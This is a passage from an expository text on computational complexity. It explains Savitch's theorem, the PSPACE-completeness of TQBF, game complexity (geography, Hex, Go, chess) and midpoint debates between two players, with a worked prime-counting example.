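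Chandra and colleagues state the result for alternating machines as NSPACE(S) ⊆ ATIME(S²), ignoring constant factors. Their machine uses existential states to write each midpoint and a universal state to choose a half. There are O(S) rounds, each taking O(S) steps.

They also deal with machines whose memory limit is hard to compute. Their alternating machine guesses the limit as well, which corresponds to Alice announcing a value for S at the start. She has no reason to understate it, because too small a value may leave her unable to defend a true claim, and if M never accepts, no value will help her.

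The proof assumes that S is at least n, because reading the whole input takes n steps. If the machine can look up any bit of the input by writing down that bit's position, the proof works for S as small as log n.

### Savitch's algorithm

Savitch used the recursion to compare branching machines with ordinary ones. He asked how much memory an ordinary machine needs to find out whether a branching machine that uses S bits of memory has any branch that accepts.

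Labelling every configuration, as in the last section, could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits of memory if configurations have 1,000 bits. Savitch's algorithm looks for a midpoint instead:

```
function reach(c, d, k):
    if k = 0:
        return whether c = d or M can get from c to d in one step
    for each configuration m:
        if reach(c, m, k - 1) and reach(m, d, k - 1):
            return true
    return false
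```

The program checks the first half of a run, erases its work except for a note that the check succeeded, and then checks the second half in the same memory. At each of the k levels, it stores only the current m and which half it is checking. For a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, that takes 100 × 1,001 = 100,100 bits, plus space for the two configurations it started with and some bookkeeping.

The program's memory is exactly as long as the debate's transcript because it stores a transcript, with one midpoint and one choice of half for each round. The program goes through the possible transcripts one after another, as the search program in the last section did for any debate.

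Since k is at most a constant times S, the memory is at most proportional to S². This gives Savitch's theorem:

NSPACE(S) ⊆ DSPACE(S²), for S at least log n.

The square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so branching machines with polynomial memory decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. *Foundations of Complexity Lesson 18* (2003) contrasts this with time, where most researchers believe there is no such polynomial relation. If there were one, P would equal NP.

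Nobody has proved that the squaring is necessary. Savitch (1970), in *Relationships between nondeterministic and deterministic tape complexities*, reduced this kind of question to the single problem of deciding whether one can get through a maze, where rooms correspond to configurations and passages to steps. If branching machines can decide some problem that ordinary machines with the same memory limit can't, then the maze problem is one such problem.

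### What the two debaters replace

Savitch's algorithm saves memory but takes far more time, because it tries every midpoint and checks both halves. With 1,000-bit configurations and 100 levels, it may have to check (2 × 2¹⁰⁰⁰)¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰¹⁰⁰ single steps. In the debate, Alice names a midpoint so that the judge doesn't have to search for one, and Bob chooses which half to check. The table shows how much work is left for the judge with help from one of them, both or neither.

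| Midpoints | Halves | Single steps to check, at most |
|---|---|---|
| judge tries all | judge checks both | 2¹⁰⁰¹⁰⁰ |
| judge tries all | Bob chooses | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Alice names one | judge checks both | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Alice names one | Bob chooses | 1 |

Alice saves the judge far more work than Bob does, but the judge needs Bob too, because with Alice alone the judge would have to read the whole computation.

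For a deterministic machine, the first row overstates how hard the problem is. One can run the machine directly, which takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and only enough memory for the current configuration. In the modulo-17 example, a version of Savitch's algorithm for exactly eight steps might check as many as (2 × 17)³ = 39,304 single steps, when eight are enough. For a deterministic computation, the debate saves the time it takes to run it.

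### Splitting into more than two parts

Halving is the simplest choice, but Alice could also divide the disputed stretch into r equal parts by naming r − 1 configurations in each round. Bob would then dispute one of the parts. The proof by induction still works, because Alice can make every part true if the whole claim is true, and at least one part is false if the whole claim is false.

More parts mean fewer rounds but a longer transcript. For 2¹⁰⁰ steps and 1,000-bit configurations, the numbers are as follows.

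| Parts per round | Rounds | Configurations stated per round | Bits in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 1 | 100,100 |
| 4 | 50 | 3 | 150,100 |
| 16 | 25 | 15 | 375,100 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,023 | 10,230,100 |

Bob contributes 100 bits in every case, because he ends up choosing one of 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The length of the rest of the transcript is proportional to (r − 1)/log₂ r, which is smallest at r = 2, so halving gives the shortest transcript.

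A designer may still prefer fewer rounds, for example when each round takes a person's time or gives a debater another chance to make a mistake. If Bob has a 1% chance of choosing wrongly in each round, he gets through 100 rounds without a mistake about 37% of the time and 25 rounds about 78% of the time. But finding the false part among 16 may be harder than choosing between two halves, so the real gain is probably smaller.

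The number of rounds can't be constant if the computation is exponentially long. For a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, Alice would have to write out the whole run to settle the debate in one round, or state about 10¹⁵ configurations in each round to settle it in two.

### Pointing straight to a wrong step

When a computation is short enough to write out, one round is a reasonable choice. Alice writes down every step, Bob points to a wrong one, and the judge checks it. In their 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method for circuits of "and" and "or" gates. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs.

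Bob has to point to a wrong *step*, which isn't the same as a wrong value. Suppose Alice writes the modulo-17 computation as

1 → 4 → 13 → 6 → 15 → 12 → 3 → 10 → 14.

The last five values are all wrong, but only the step from 6 to 15 breaks the rule. If Bob points to the step from 10 to 14, the judge computes 3 × 10 + 1 = 31, finds the remainder is 14, and gives the win to Alice.

Bob can't refute Alice just by naming a wrong step if she hasn't yet said what happens at that step. He can name a step even when the run is too long to write out, since the number of a step among 2¹⁰⁰ takes only 100 bits. But suppose Alice has claimed only that the result after eight steps is 14, and Bob answers that the eighth step is wrong. She can now say that the value before it was 10. The step from 10 to 14 is correct, and the judge has no way of knowing that the seventh value should have been 16. In a midpoint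 debate, Alice would also have had to defend how she got from 1 to 10. The repeated halving makes her commit to both ends of the disputed step before anyone knows which step it will be. She has to state whole configurations to do this, so computations whose configurations are too large to state need another way to make her commit.

Arguments in words raise a related problem, because a judge may not be able to check a step in isolation. Irving and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof thousands of pages long that uses concepts the judge has never met. Bob says that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake. Alice answers that it follows from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6. By calling the lemma the *first* mistake, Bob has accepted everything before it, so he can't go on to attack Theorem 14.2 and then whatever Alice uses to support it, which might make the debate very long.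 The debate can then narrow to one inference, and the judge may be able to see that the conclusion follows without knowing what all the words mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and leave open whether people are good at checking such inferences.

In a deterministic midpoint debate, Bob can look for the first mistake by disputing the first half whenever Alice's midpoint is wrong and the second half whenever it is right. Each disputed stretch then starts with a correct configuration and ends with an incorrect one, including the single step that the judge checks at the end. To follow this rule, Bob needs to know only the correct configuration at each round's midpoint.

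### Computations that branch

The induction doesn't require M to have only one possible next step, so the debate works for branching machines too. For example, suppose a network has a million towns, some of its roads are one-way, and Alice claims that one can drive from one town to another. Each town is a configuration, and each road is a possible step in the direction it allows. A route that doesn't visit any town twice has at most 999,999 roads, which is less than 2²⁰, and 20 bits are enough to name a town. The debate therefore takes 20 rounds and 20 × 21 = 420 bits. At the end, the judge checks whether a single road exists.

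Alice can use any route that is short enough, and in a later round she can switch to another route between the same two towns. But the town she names as the midpoint has to be close enough to both ends. If the limit is eight roads and the only route has exactly eight, and she names the town after the sixth road, Bob can dispute the claim that it can be reached within four roads. He then wins even though the route exists.

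Irving and colleagues point out that random steps are different because Alice could choose an outcome that is possible at every step but extremely unlikely overall.

The choice between deterministic and branching computations also affects how Alice argues that a machine rejects. A deterministic machine that always halts has a single run, so she can claim that its starting configuration leads to a rejecting one and defend this with midpoints as before. With a branching machine, one rejecting run doesn't show that the machine rejects, because another branch may accept. To argue that no branch accepts, Alice has to exchange roles with Bob. He claims that an accepting run exists and names the midpoints, while she chooses which half to dispute. In the example with the million towns, Alice would argue that there is no route, and Bob would have to name a town as the midpoint of the route he claims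 exists.

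## Turning the midpoint debate into a single formula

The judge in a midpoint debate runs one step of a particular machine, so a different problem needs a different judge. In 1973, Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer found a way to write the whole debate as a quantified Boolean formula. The judge then only has to evaluate formulas, whatever the original problem was.

This proved that TQBF is PSPACE-complete, the textbook theorem that the 2018 proof relies on. TQBF is in PSPACE because a search program like the one for debates can decide it in polynomial space. Beame (2016) writes out the program for formulas in *PSPACE-completeness, Savitch's Theorem*. The harder part is translating every PSPACE problem into TQBF, which uses Savitch's midpoints.

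Stockmeyer and Meyer came to quantified formulas by asking how hard it is to decide whether a Boolean formula has a shorter equivalent, as Fortnow (2005) recounts in *Beyond NP*. This led them to define the polynomial hierarchy. For each level they found a hardest problem, which is TQBF with a limit on how often ∃ and ∀ alternate. Removing the limit gives TQBF itself. Fortnow adds that, without realising it, they had found a new way to view memory limits, through alternation.

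### A configuration in bits

To write a claim about configurations as a formula, we first need Boolean variables that describe a configuration. Goldberg (2022), in *PSPACE-completeness and Quantified Boolean Formulae*, uses one variable for each fact that could be true of it:

- State(q) is 1 if the machine is in state q.
- Head(i) is 1 if the head is on cell i.
- Cell(i, a) is 1 if cell i contains the symbol a.

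A machine with ten states and 100 cells, each holding 0, 1 or a blank, needs 10 + 100 + 300 = 410 variables. Most of the 2⁴¹⁰ ways to set them make no sense, because they put the machine in two states at once or leave a cell with no symbol. A formula called Conf rules these out by requiring exactly one state, one head position and one symbol per cell.

The formula Next(c, d) has to be true exactly when the machine can get from c to d in one step. Besides Conf for both configurations, it makes two demands, where a prime marks the variables of d. First, a cell without the head on it keeps its symbol, so for every cell i and symbol a,

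Head(i) ∨ (Cell(i, a) ↔ Cell′(i, a)),

where ↔ means that both sides have the same value. Second, the machine follows its instructions. Suppose that in state 3, on reading 0, it writes 1, moves right and enters state 5. Then for every cell i that has a neighbour on its right,

(State(3) ∧ Head(i) ∧ Cell(i, 0)) → (State′(5) ∧ Cell′(i, 1) ∧ Head′(i + 1)).

If the machine can choose between several steps, the right-hand side becomes an "or" of the possible results.

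Goldberg writes the first demand differently, listing all the other cells for each head position. For 100 cells, that makes 9,900 pairs instead of 100 cells. Beame gives the size of a careful one-step formula as O(S), where S is the machine's memory. A one-step formula of quadratic size would also work, since the final formula contains it only once.

### Why the obvious formula is too long

As in the last section, Rₖ(c, d) stands for the claim that c leads to d within 2ᵏ steps. For k = 0, it is the formula

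R₀(c, d) = (c = d) ∨ Next(c, d),

where c = d compares the two configurations bit by bit. The obvious way to continue is to copy the rule for midpoints:

Rₖ(c, d) = ∃m (Rₖ₋₁(c, m) ∧ Rₖ₋₁(m, d)).

Here ∃m stands for a block of quantifiers, one for each bit of m. The formula is correct, but Rₖ₋₁ appears in it twice. For k = 2, there are four copies of R₀:

∃m (∃p (R₀(c, p) ∧ R₀(p, m)) ∧ ∃q (R₀(m, q) ∧ R₀(q, d))).

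For k = 100, there are 2¹⁰⁰ copies and 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 midpoints, so nobody could write the formula down.

This formula has only ∃ quantifiers, so in its game Alice writes out the whole run and Bob makes no moves. If there were always such a formula of polynomial length, its satisfying values would be a witness that the judge could check, and every PSPACE problem would be in NP. A short formula therefore almost certainly has to include moves for Bob.

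### One copy for both halves

The repair is to write Rₖ₋₁ once, for a pair of configurations u and v that can stand for either half:

Rₖ(c, d) = ∃m ∀u ∀v ( ((u = c ∧ v = m) ∨ (u = m ∧ v = d)) → Rₖ₋₁(u, v) ).

For a given m, the part before the arrow is true only for the pairs (c, m) and (m, d), so the implication is automatically true for any other pair. The formula therefore requires only that Rₖ₋₁ hold for these two pairs, just as the obvious formula did. Similarly, a programmer can replace two copies of a piece of code with a loop that runs it twice.

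For k = 2, with the start and end of the run included, the complete formula is:

```
∃c ∃d ( Start(c) ∧ End(d) ∧
  ∃m₁ ∀u₁ ∀v₁ ( ((u₁ = c ∧ v₁ = m₁) ∨ (u₁ = m₁ ∧ v₁ = d)) →
    ∃m₂ ∀u₂ ∀v₂ ( ((u₂ = u₁ ∧ v₂ = m₂) ∨ (u₂ = m₂ ∧ v₂ = v₁)) →
      (u₂ = v₂ ∨ Next(u₂, v₂)) ) ) )
```

Start(c) fixes every bit of c so that the machine is in its starting state with the head on the first cell, the first n cells contain the input, and the rest are blank. End(d) requires d to be a configuration in an accepting state.

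Each block of quantifiers is a move in the midpoint debate. The last column of the table gives an example from the arithmetic modulo 17, where each step replaces x by the remainder of 3x + 1. Alice claims that 1 leads to 14 in exactly four steps, although the correct result is 2. (For exactly four steps, the last line of the formula is just Next(u₂, v₂).)

| Quantifiers | Player | Move | Example |
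|---|---|---|---|
| ∃c ∃d | Alice | writes the start and names the end | 1 and 14 |
| ∃m₁ | Alice | names a midpoint | 13 |
| ∀u₁ ∀v₁ | Bob | copies the two ends of the half he disputes | 13 and 14 |
| ∃m₂ | Alice | names a midpoint of that half | 6 |
| ∀u₂ ∀v₂ | Bob | copies the two ends again | 6 and 14 |

Bob has copied correctly both times, so both conditions before the arrows are true. The last line is false, because 3 × 6 + 1 = 19, which leaves 2, not 14. So the whole formula is false for these values, and Bob wins. If he had written 7 and 14 in his first move, the first condition would have been false and Alice would have won, even though her claim was wrong.

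The number of levels, k, also has to be large enough. Goldberg uses the same polynomial for k and the number of cells, which works only if it is large enough for both. The machine with 410 variables has 3¹⁰⁰ × 100 × 10 configurations, a little over 2¹⁶⁸, so k should be 169. With k = 100, the formula could be false even though the machine accepts.

### Letting Bob answer with one bit

It is wasteful to have Bob copy two configurations when he is only choosing a half. The University of Washington's *Lecture 29* has a version in which he gives a single bit b and Alice does the copying:

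Rₖ(c, d) = ∃m ∀b ∃u ∃v ( (b → (u = c ∧ v = m)) ∧ (¬b → (u = m ∧ v = d)) ∧ Rₖ₋₁(u, v) ).

Bob disputes the first half if b = 1 and the second half if b = 0. The formula now joins the conditions on the copies to the rest with ∧ instead of →, so Alice loses if she copies wrongly.

The midpoint debate in the last section needed no copies because the judge tracked the disputed half while reading the transcript. A formula can't update c and d this way, but it can define the final pair in terms of all of Bob's bits. The disputed step starts at the midpoint from the last round in which he chose the second half, or at c if he never did. It ends at the midpoint from the last round in which he chose the first half, or at d if he never did. With these conditions written into the formula, Alice needs to copy only one pair, at the end.

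### How long the formula is

As in the last section, each configuration has S = 1,000 bits and there are k = 100 levels. In the version where Bob copies the pair, each level adds 3,000 variables, 1,000 each for m, u and v, and four comparisons between configurations, or 4,000 comparisons between bits. Each bit comparison x ↔ y takes four literals when written as (¬x ∨ y) ∧ (x ∨ ¬y).

| | Each level | 100 levels |
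|---|---|---|
| variables | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| bit comparisons | 4,000 | 400,000 |
| literals | 16,000 | 1,600,000 |

The single copy of R₀ adds under a million literals for a machine like the one above, even in the quadratic version. Each literal takes 20 bits, 19 to identify one of about 300,000 variables and one to record whether it is negated. The whole formula therefore fits into about 6 megabytes, while the obvious formula would contain 2¹⁰⁰ copies of R₀, which is more than 10³⁰.

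Beame gives the general size as O(S log T) for a computation of at most T steps. Since log T is at most a constant times S, this is O(S²). This counts each variable as one symbol, so writing out long variable names adds a logarithmic factor. A program can print the formula in polynomial time because every level has the same text with different variable names.

### Quantifiers in front, in turn, and clauses

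In the formula for k = 2, some quantifiers come after an arrow, but TQBF needs them all at the front. We can move them there without changing the formula's meaning, because "A → ∃m B" is equivalent to "∃m (A → B)" if m does not occur in A, and the same holds for ∀. The players still move in the same order. Only a quantifier to the left of an arrow would have to switch between ∃ and ∀, and this formula has none there.

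If each statement is a whole block of bits, the players already take turns. Alice opens with c, d and m₁, Bob answers with u₁ and v₁, and so on, for a total of 200 statements over 100 levels. If the rules allow only one bit per move, the designer puts dummy variables between consecutive bits from the same player, which roughly doubles the number of variables.

Many results about TQBF also assume that the part without quantifiers is in conjunctive normal form with at most three literals per clause (3-CNF). Multiplying out brackets can produce far too many clauses. For example, (x₁ ∧ y₁) ∨ … ∨ (x₁₀₀ ∧ y₁₀₀) becomes 2¹⁰⁰ of them. The usual remedy is to give each part of the formula a variable of its own. If z stands for x ∧ y, three clauses make sure that z has the right value:

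(¬z ∨ x) ∧ (¬z ∨ y) ∧ (z ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬y).

Hadzilacos (2025), in *Restricted forms of TQBF that are PSPACE-complete*, puts all these new variables at the end of the prefix and quantifies them with ∃. Alice then sets them after all the other moves, when only one setting is correct, so in effect she writes out the judge's calculation. Fortnow notes that Stockmeyer and Meyer had already proved PSPACE-completeness for 3-CNF.

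Hadzilacos also obtains the reverse form, an "or" of "ands" with at most three literals each. Such formulas are easy to decide if every quantifier is ∃, because you only need to find one "and" that doesn't contain both a variable and its negation. With both ∃ and ∀, they are as hard as TQBF, since Bob now sets the extra variables at the end.

### One judge for every problem

Completeness lets a designer split the work between a translator and a judge. The translator is written for one problem and turns the input into a formula before the debate starts. The judge evaluates that formula on the players' bits and is the same for every problem in PSPACE. The designer also has to prove only once that the right player can win the formula game. For a new problem, the designer has to check that the machine decides it, that the limits on memory and running time are high enough, and that the translator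 writes the right formula.

We could also get a universal judge without the formula, by giving the midpoint judge the machine's instructions as part of its input. But TQBF is also a test for other kinds of debate. If a new format decides TQBF, it decides every PSPACE problem, provided the judge's work includes translating the problem into a formula.

This generality makes the argument impossible for people to follow. For example, when the machine from the first section counts the three-colourings of a road network, Alice's first midpoint is a snapshot of its memory after 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, which may come halfway through adding 1 to the counter. Her statement consists of bits for the state, the head position and the symbol in each cell. Even someone who knows the road network well couldn't tell whether it was true, and a false midpoint may differ from the correct one in a single cell. If Bob wins,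 the judge can point to a broken rule about that cell, but a person learns nothing from this about the number of colourings.

A designer who already has a debate with meaningful moves can keep those moves in the formula. Sudan derives the completeness of TQBF from alternating machines, and the same idea turns any debate with a polynomial-time judge H into a formula. The players' statements become the first variables. H runs for only polynomially many steps, so Alice can write out its whole run in a final block of ∃ variables, and the formula checks each step with Next. A correct run that ends in a win for Alice exists exactly when H gives her the win. In the debate about shorter formulas, both original moves would stay unchanged, and only Alice's last statement, the record of the judge's check, would be unreadable.

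## Board games and counting problems as debates

The formula for a long computation turns every PSPACE problem into a debate, but the debate's statements mean nothing to a person. For many problems, better moves come from the problem itself. Debaters can decide who wins a game by playing it, and how many objects of some kind exist by arguing about smaller and smaller parts of the count.

### Geography

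In the children's game of geography, players take turns naming places. Each name must begin with the last letter of the one before, and nobody may repeat a name. The first player who gets stuck loses. After Oslo, for example, one player might say Ottawa and the other Athens.

Generalised geography can be played on any directed graph, which is a set of nodes joined by one-way arrows. A marker starts on a given node. The players take turns moving it along an arrow to a node it hasn't visited, and a player who can't move loses. The question is whether the first player has a winning strategy.

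Alice and Bob debate this by playing the game, with Alice moving first. The transcript lists the nodes they move to, and the judge checks that each move follows an arrow and reaches a new node. Whoever makes the first illegal move loses. A player who is stuck has to make one, so the debate needs no rule about resigning. In a graph with N nodes, the players can make at most N − 1 legal moves, so N statements are always enough, which puts geography in PSPACE.

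Thomas Schaefer proved in the 1970s that it is also PSPACE-complete. In *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) show how to translate a quantified Boolean formula into a graph on which Alice can win exactly when the formula is true. They assume that the quantifiers alternate, starting with ∃ and ending with ∀, which can be arranged by adding dummy variables.

The graph has a diamond of four nodes for each variable and a node for each clause. Each literal in a clause also has its own node, with an arrow back to one side of a diamond. Here are the diamond for a variable x and a clause that contains x:

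```
                top of x
                /      \
               v        v
  +------->  x = 1     x = 0
  |             \      /
  |              v    v
  |            bottom of x
  |                 |
  |                 v
  |         (later variables)
  |                 |
  |                 v
  |          clause (x ∨ ...)
  |                 |
  |                 v
  +------------ literal x
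```

The player to move at the top of a diamond chooses a side, which sets that diamond's variable. The next two moves, to the bottom and on to the next diamond, are forced. Each diamond therefore takes three moves, so the players take turns choosing sides. From the last diamond, Bob moves to a clause, and Alice moves to a literal in it.

Alice wins exactly when the literal she chooses is true. Suppose she chooses x. If x = 1, the marker has already visited the node that the arrow leads to, so Bob is stuck and Alice wins. If x = 0, that node is new and Bob can move there. Its only arrow leads to the bottom of the diamond, which the marker has already visited, so Alice is stuck and loses.

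The four-variable formula from the earlier sections,

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄),

becomes a graph with 16 + 4 + 8 = 28 nodes. If the players choose 1, 0, 1, 0 and Bob picks the third clause, Alice moves to ¬x₂ and Bob is stuck after 13 moves. If Alice makes the mistake of choosing x₃ = 0, Bob picks the second clause. Neither of its literals is true, so she loses one move later.

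A gadget like this can fail if the rules change slightly. In the version in Goldberg's slides, players can't use an *arrow* twice, but the marker can return to a node. On the graph above, Bob could then move to the x = 1 side even after the marker had been there. The players would have already used the only arrow out of it, so Alice would lose by choosing a true literal, and this version of geography therefore needs a different graph.

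### Hex, Go and chess on boards of any size

An ordinary chessboard has a finite number of positions, so in principle a table could list the winner for each one. To study how the difficulty grows with board size, complexity theorists ask who wins from a given position on an n × n board.

Even and Tarjan (1976), in *A Combinatorial Problem Which Is Complete in Polynomial Space*, studied a generalisation of the board game Hex. Two players take turns claiming nodes of a graph, and one tries to connect two given nodes while the other tries to prevent it. They showed that if a polynomial-time procedure could decide who wins, P would equal PSPACE. The game has at most as many turns as the graph has nodes, so deciding the winner is in PSPACE.

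Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that deciding the winner in Go is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Their proof turns a geography graph into a Go position. Black has almost surrounded a group of white stones so large that the game depends on whether it survives. White can save it only by escaping through a gap and connecting to a group that Black can't capture. The gap leads into a network of channels laid out like the graph, and the pattern of stones at each fork determines which player chooses the direction. A player who departs from the intended moves soon loses.

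The arrows in a geography graph may cross, but channels on a flat board can't, so the proof first replaces every crossing with a small crossing-free piece of graph that doesn't change who wins.

Lichtenstein and Sipser didn't claim that Go is PSPACE-*complete*, because they knew of no polynomial limit on the length of a game and so couldn't show that Go is in PSPACE. They also pointed out that their result might not apply to games that start from an empty board.

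Chess without a move limit is harder still. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. Zhang (2022), in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*, outlines their proof, which starts from another game on formulas. Each player owns some variables with initial values and must change exactly one on each turn. Each player also has a formula and loses by making it true.

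Fraenkel and Lichtenstein built this game out of chess pieces. Moving a rook changes the value of a variable. When a player makes the losing formula true, an opposing queen can escape the structure that holds it and give checkmate.

In the TQBF game, the players set each variable once and then stop. Here they can change a variable back, so the game can go on for exponentially many moves. The positions may be unlike any that arise in a real game, and Fraenkel and Lichtenstein doubted that players could easily reach them from a reasonable start.

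John Robson proved in 1983 that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules (Bläser and Czerner, 2026, *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History*). These rules include the ko rule, which forbids a player from immediately recapturing a single stone if this would restore the previous position. But when three such captures are available on different parts of the board, the players can still repeat the same cycle of positions forever. This sometimes happens in professional games, which then end without a result.

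We know more about how hard EXPTIME-complete games are than about how hard PSPACE-complete games are. No polynomial-time procedure can decide who wins at n × n chess, which is EXPTIME-complete, because EXPTIME is provably larger than P. Geography is PSPACE-complete, so it has no polynomial-time solution if P and PSPACE differ, but nobody has proved that they do.

*Fundamentals of Computing* (Levin, 2020) describes a game played on a single row of cells, with one side's pieces on the left and the other's on the right. Pieces fight only at the border. A fixed rule decides who wins each fight, and the winner replaces the loser's piece with one of its own, chosen from a table of permitted replacements. Although the rules are simple, deciding which side wins the game takes exponential time.

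### What a move limit changes

If a game lasts at most polynomially many moves, the search program for debates can decide who wins, so the problem is in PSPACE.

Without a limit on the number of moves, the transcript may not fit in polynomial memory, but a single position still does. The problem is then in EXPTIME, because alternating machines with polynomial memory decide exactly the problems in that class. This is only an upper bound, and a long game can still be easy to decide. If two players take turns adding 1 to a 100-bit counter until it overflows, the game lasts 2¹⁰⁰ moves, but the winner depends only on who starts.

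A rule against repeating positions makes every game finite, but it can make the winner harder to determine. The legal moves then depend on all earlier positions, and there may be exponentially many. Robson proved in 1984 that chess and checkers with such a rule are EXPSPACE-complete. Geography also forbids repetition, but its list of visited nodes is short.

The question has been open since then for Go under Chinese rules, which forbid repetition. Bläser and Czerner proved that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete when the input includes both the current position and a Boolean circuit that recognises the positions that have already occurred. They left open whether it is equally hard when the input contains only the current position.

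The table collects the results.

| Game | What limits its length | Deciding who wins | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | players visit each node at most once | PSPACE-complete | Schaefer |
| Generalised Hex | players claim each node at most once | PSPACE-complete | Even and Tarjan, 1976 |
| Chess | polynomial move limit | PSPACE-complete | Storer, 1983 |
| Chess | nothing | EXPTIME-complete | Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981 |
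| Go | nothing (ko rule only) | EXPTIME-complete | Robson, 1983 |
| Chess, checkers | no repeated positions | EXPSPACE-complete | Robson, 1984 |
| Go | no repeated positions | open | |

People often leave out the limit on a game's length. In his slides, Sudan puts a game in PSPACE whenever winning depends only on the current configuration. Chess without a move limit meets that condition, so the claim would make PSPACE equal to EXPTIME. The slides also list Go as PSPACE-complete. In a mailing-list post, Hearn traces other claims of this kind to a textbook by Christos Papadimitriou, who proved the result for a modified Go that can't last exponentially long.

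### Choosing the limit

James Storer's 1983 result concerns whether White can force a win within k moves, where k is at most polynomial in n. A paper on chess problems by Brunner and Demaine covers other values of k. If k is constant, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. For mate in two, a program has to try a move by White, a reply and another move by White, which makes 27,000 lines if there are 30 legal moves each time. If k is exponential, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, just as it is without a limit.

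A draw rule can limit a game's length without fixing the number of moves in advance. In their study of checkers, Fraenkel and others declared a draw after n³ moves by each player without a capture or an advance by an ordinary piece. An n × n board has room for at most n² pieces, so there are at most n² captures. Each ordinary piece can advance at most n rows before it becomes a king, so there are at most n³ advances. The game therefore takes no more than about 2n³ × (n³ + n²) moves. On an 8 × 8 board that is roughly 590,000, far longer than any real game, but it is polynomial in n, and under this rule checkers is PSPACE-complete.

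The limit on a game's length has to be automatic. Shitov (2014) notes in *Chess God's number grows exponentially* that the fifty-move rule in chess doesn't end a game by itself, since the players may continue if neither wants a draw. The paper also proves that on larger boards, some pairs of legal positions are exponentially many moves apart, so a debate about whether the players can get from one to the other can't consist of just playing the moves.

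A move limit also changes the question the debate decides. If Alice plays White and has 100 moves to give checkmate, the debate decides whether White can force a win *within 100 moves*. If she runs out of moves, Bob wins the debate, even though Black may still be in a losing position. The designer can raise the limit, which makes more work for the judge, or accept the narrower question.

In Go, a limit of several hundred moves would rarely matter in practice. Irving and colleagues note that professional games very rarely last more than 400 moves, although John Tromp and Gunnar Farnebäck constructed artificial games that last over 10⁴⁷ moves.

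### Arguing that a question can't be settled

Irving and colleagues propose letting a debater answer that the question is too hard to settle within the limit. The debater must defend this answer like any other, because otherwise anyone with a losing case could avoid defeat by claiming that the question is too hard.

Suppose a debate can last 100 moves, but the losing side in a game could hold out longer. Alice may then claim that 100 moves won't settle who wins. Bob disagrees, so they play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins the game within 100 moves, he wins the debate. Otherwise, Alice wins it.

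This turns "too long to settle" into a yes-or-no question, whether Bob's side can force a win in time. The game that decides this question has at most 100 moves, so the theorem applies. Irving and colleagues say that Bob proves the game can be decided quickly if he wins it in time, but his win proves this only if Alice delayed as well as she could.

To defend her answer, Alice must show that a player can keep the game going, not just that long games exist. Go has games of 10⁴⁷ moves, but a position is still decidable in 400 moves if one player can force a win in 50. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with two small game trees that end in scores. The debaters may play only two moves, and the question is whether the score is at most 4. Both trees have lines three moves long. In the first, the player who wants a low score can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so the long lines don't matter.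 In the second, that player can avoid a long line only by accepting a score of 10, so two moves can't settle the question.

The standard is harder to set when the judges are people. In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets or makes hard to compare. If the judge accepts claims like Alice's too readily, the best strategy is always to say that nothing is certain, and debate becomes useless. Irving and colleagues think a designer would notice this. A designer would find it harder to notice the opposite error, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but the opponent can't convince the judge of it.

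### Counting the primes below 64

A debate lets the judge test a count by looking at a single object, even though counting seems to require looking at all of them. Irving and colleagues use prime numbers as their example. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims that there are 19.

In each round, she splits the disputed interval in half and states how many primes each half contains. The judge checks that her two counts add up to the disputed total, and Bob chooses which half to continue with. Below, [a, b) stands for the whole numbers from a up to but not including b.

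| Disputed interval | Alice's count | True count | Alice's split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 64) | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | [32, 64) |
| [32, 64) | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | [48, 64) |
| [48, 64) | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | [56, 64) |
| [56, 64) | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | [60, 64) |
| [60, 64) | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | [62, 64) |
| [62, 64) | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 63 |

After six rounds, Alice has to defend the claim that 63 is prime. The judge tests it, finds that 63 = 7 × 9, and declares Bob the winner. In all, the judge has done six additions and one primality test.

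Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, for example by splitting 19 into 12 and 7. Bob would then have disputed the lower half. If the total is wrong and the two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong, so he always has a false count to dispute. If the total is right, Alice can state the true counts and win whichever one he disputes.

Without the additions, Alice could falsely claim 19 primes in total and then truthfully state that the halves contain 11 and 7. Bob would have no false half to dispute, so Alice would win.

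The judge doesn't have to calculate the midpoints. If Bob writes 0 for the lower half and 1 for the upper half, his choices are the digits of the final number in binary. Here they are 111111, which is 63.

For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes 100 rounds. The judge does 100 additions of numbers with at most 100 bits and tests one number for primality, which takes polynomial time. Without a debate, the judge would have to compute the count alone. According to Irving and colleagues, the best known method takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for the primes below 2ⁿ, which is about 10¹⁵ steps for n = 100.

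The debate resembles the midpoint debate about a program that goes through the numbers in order and counts the primes. Halfway through, the program's memory would contain the number 32 and the count 11. A general midpoint debate has to continue until it reaches one step of the machine, perhaps in the middle of a division. This debate stops when it reaches a single number, because the judge can do the rest of the check alone. A person can also understand everything Alice says.

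### Other counts

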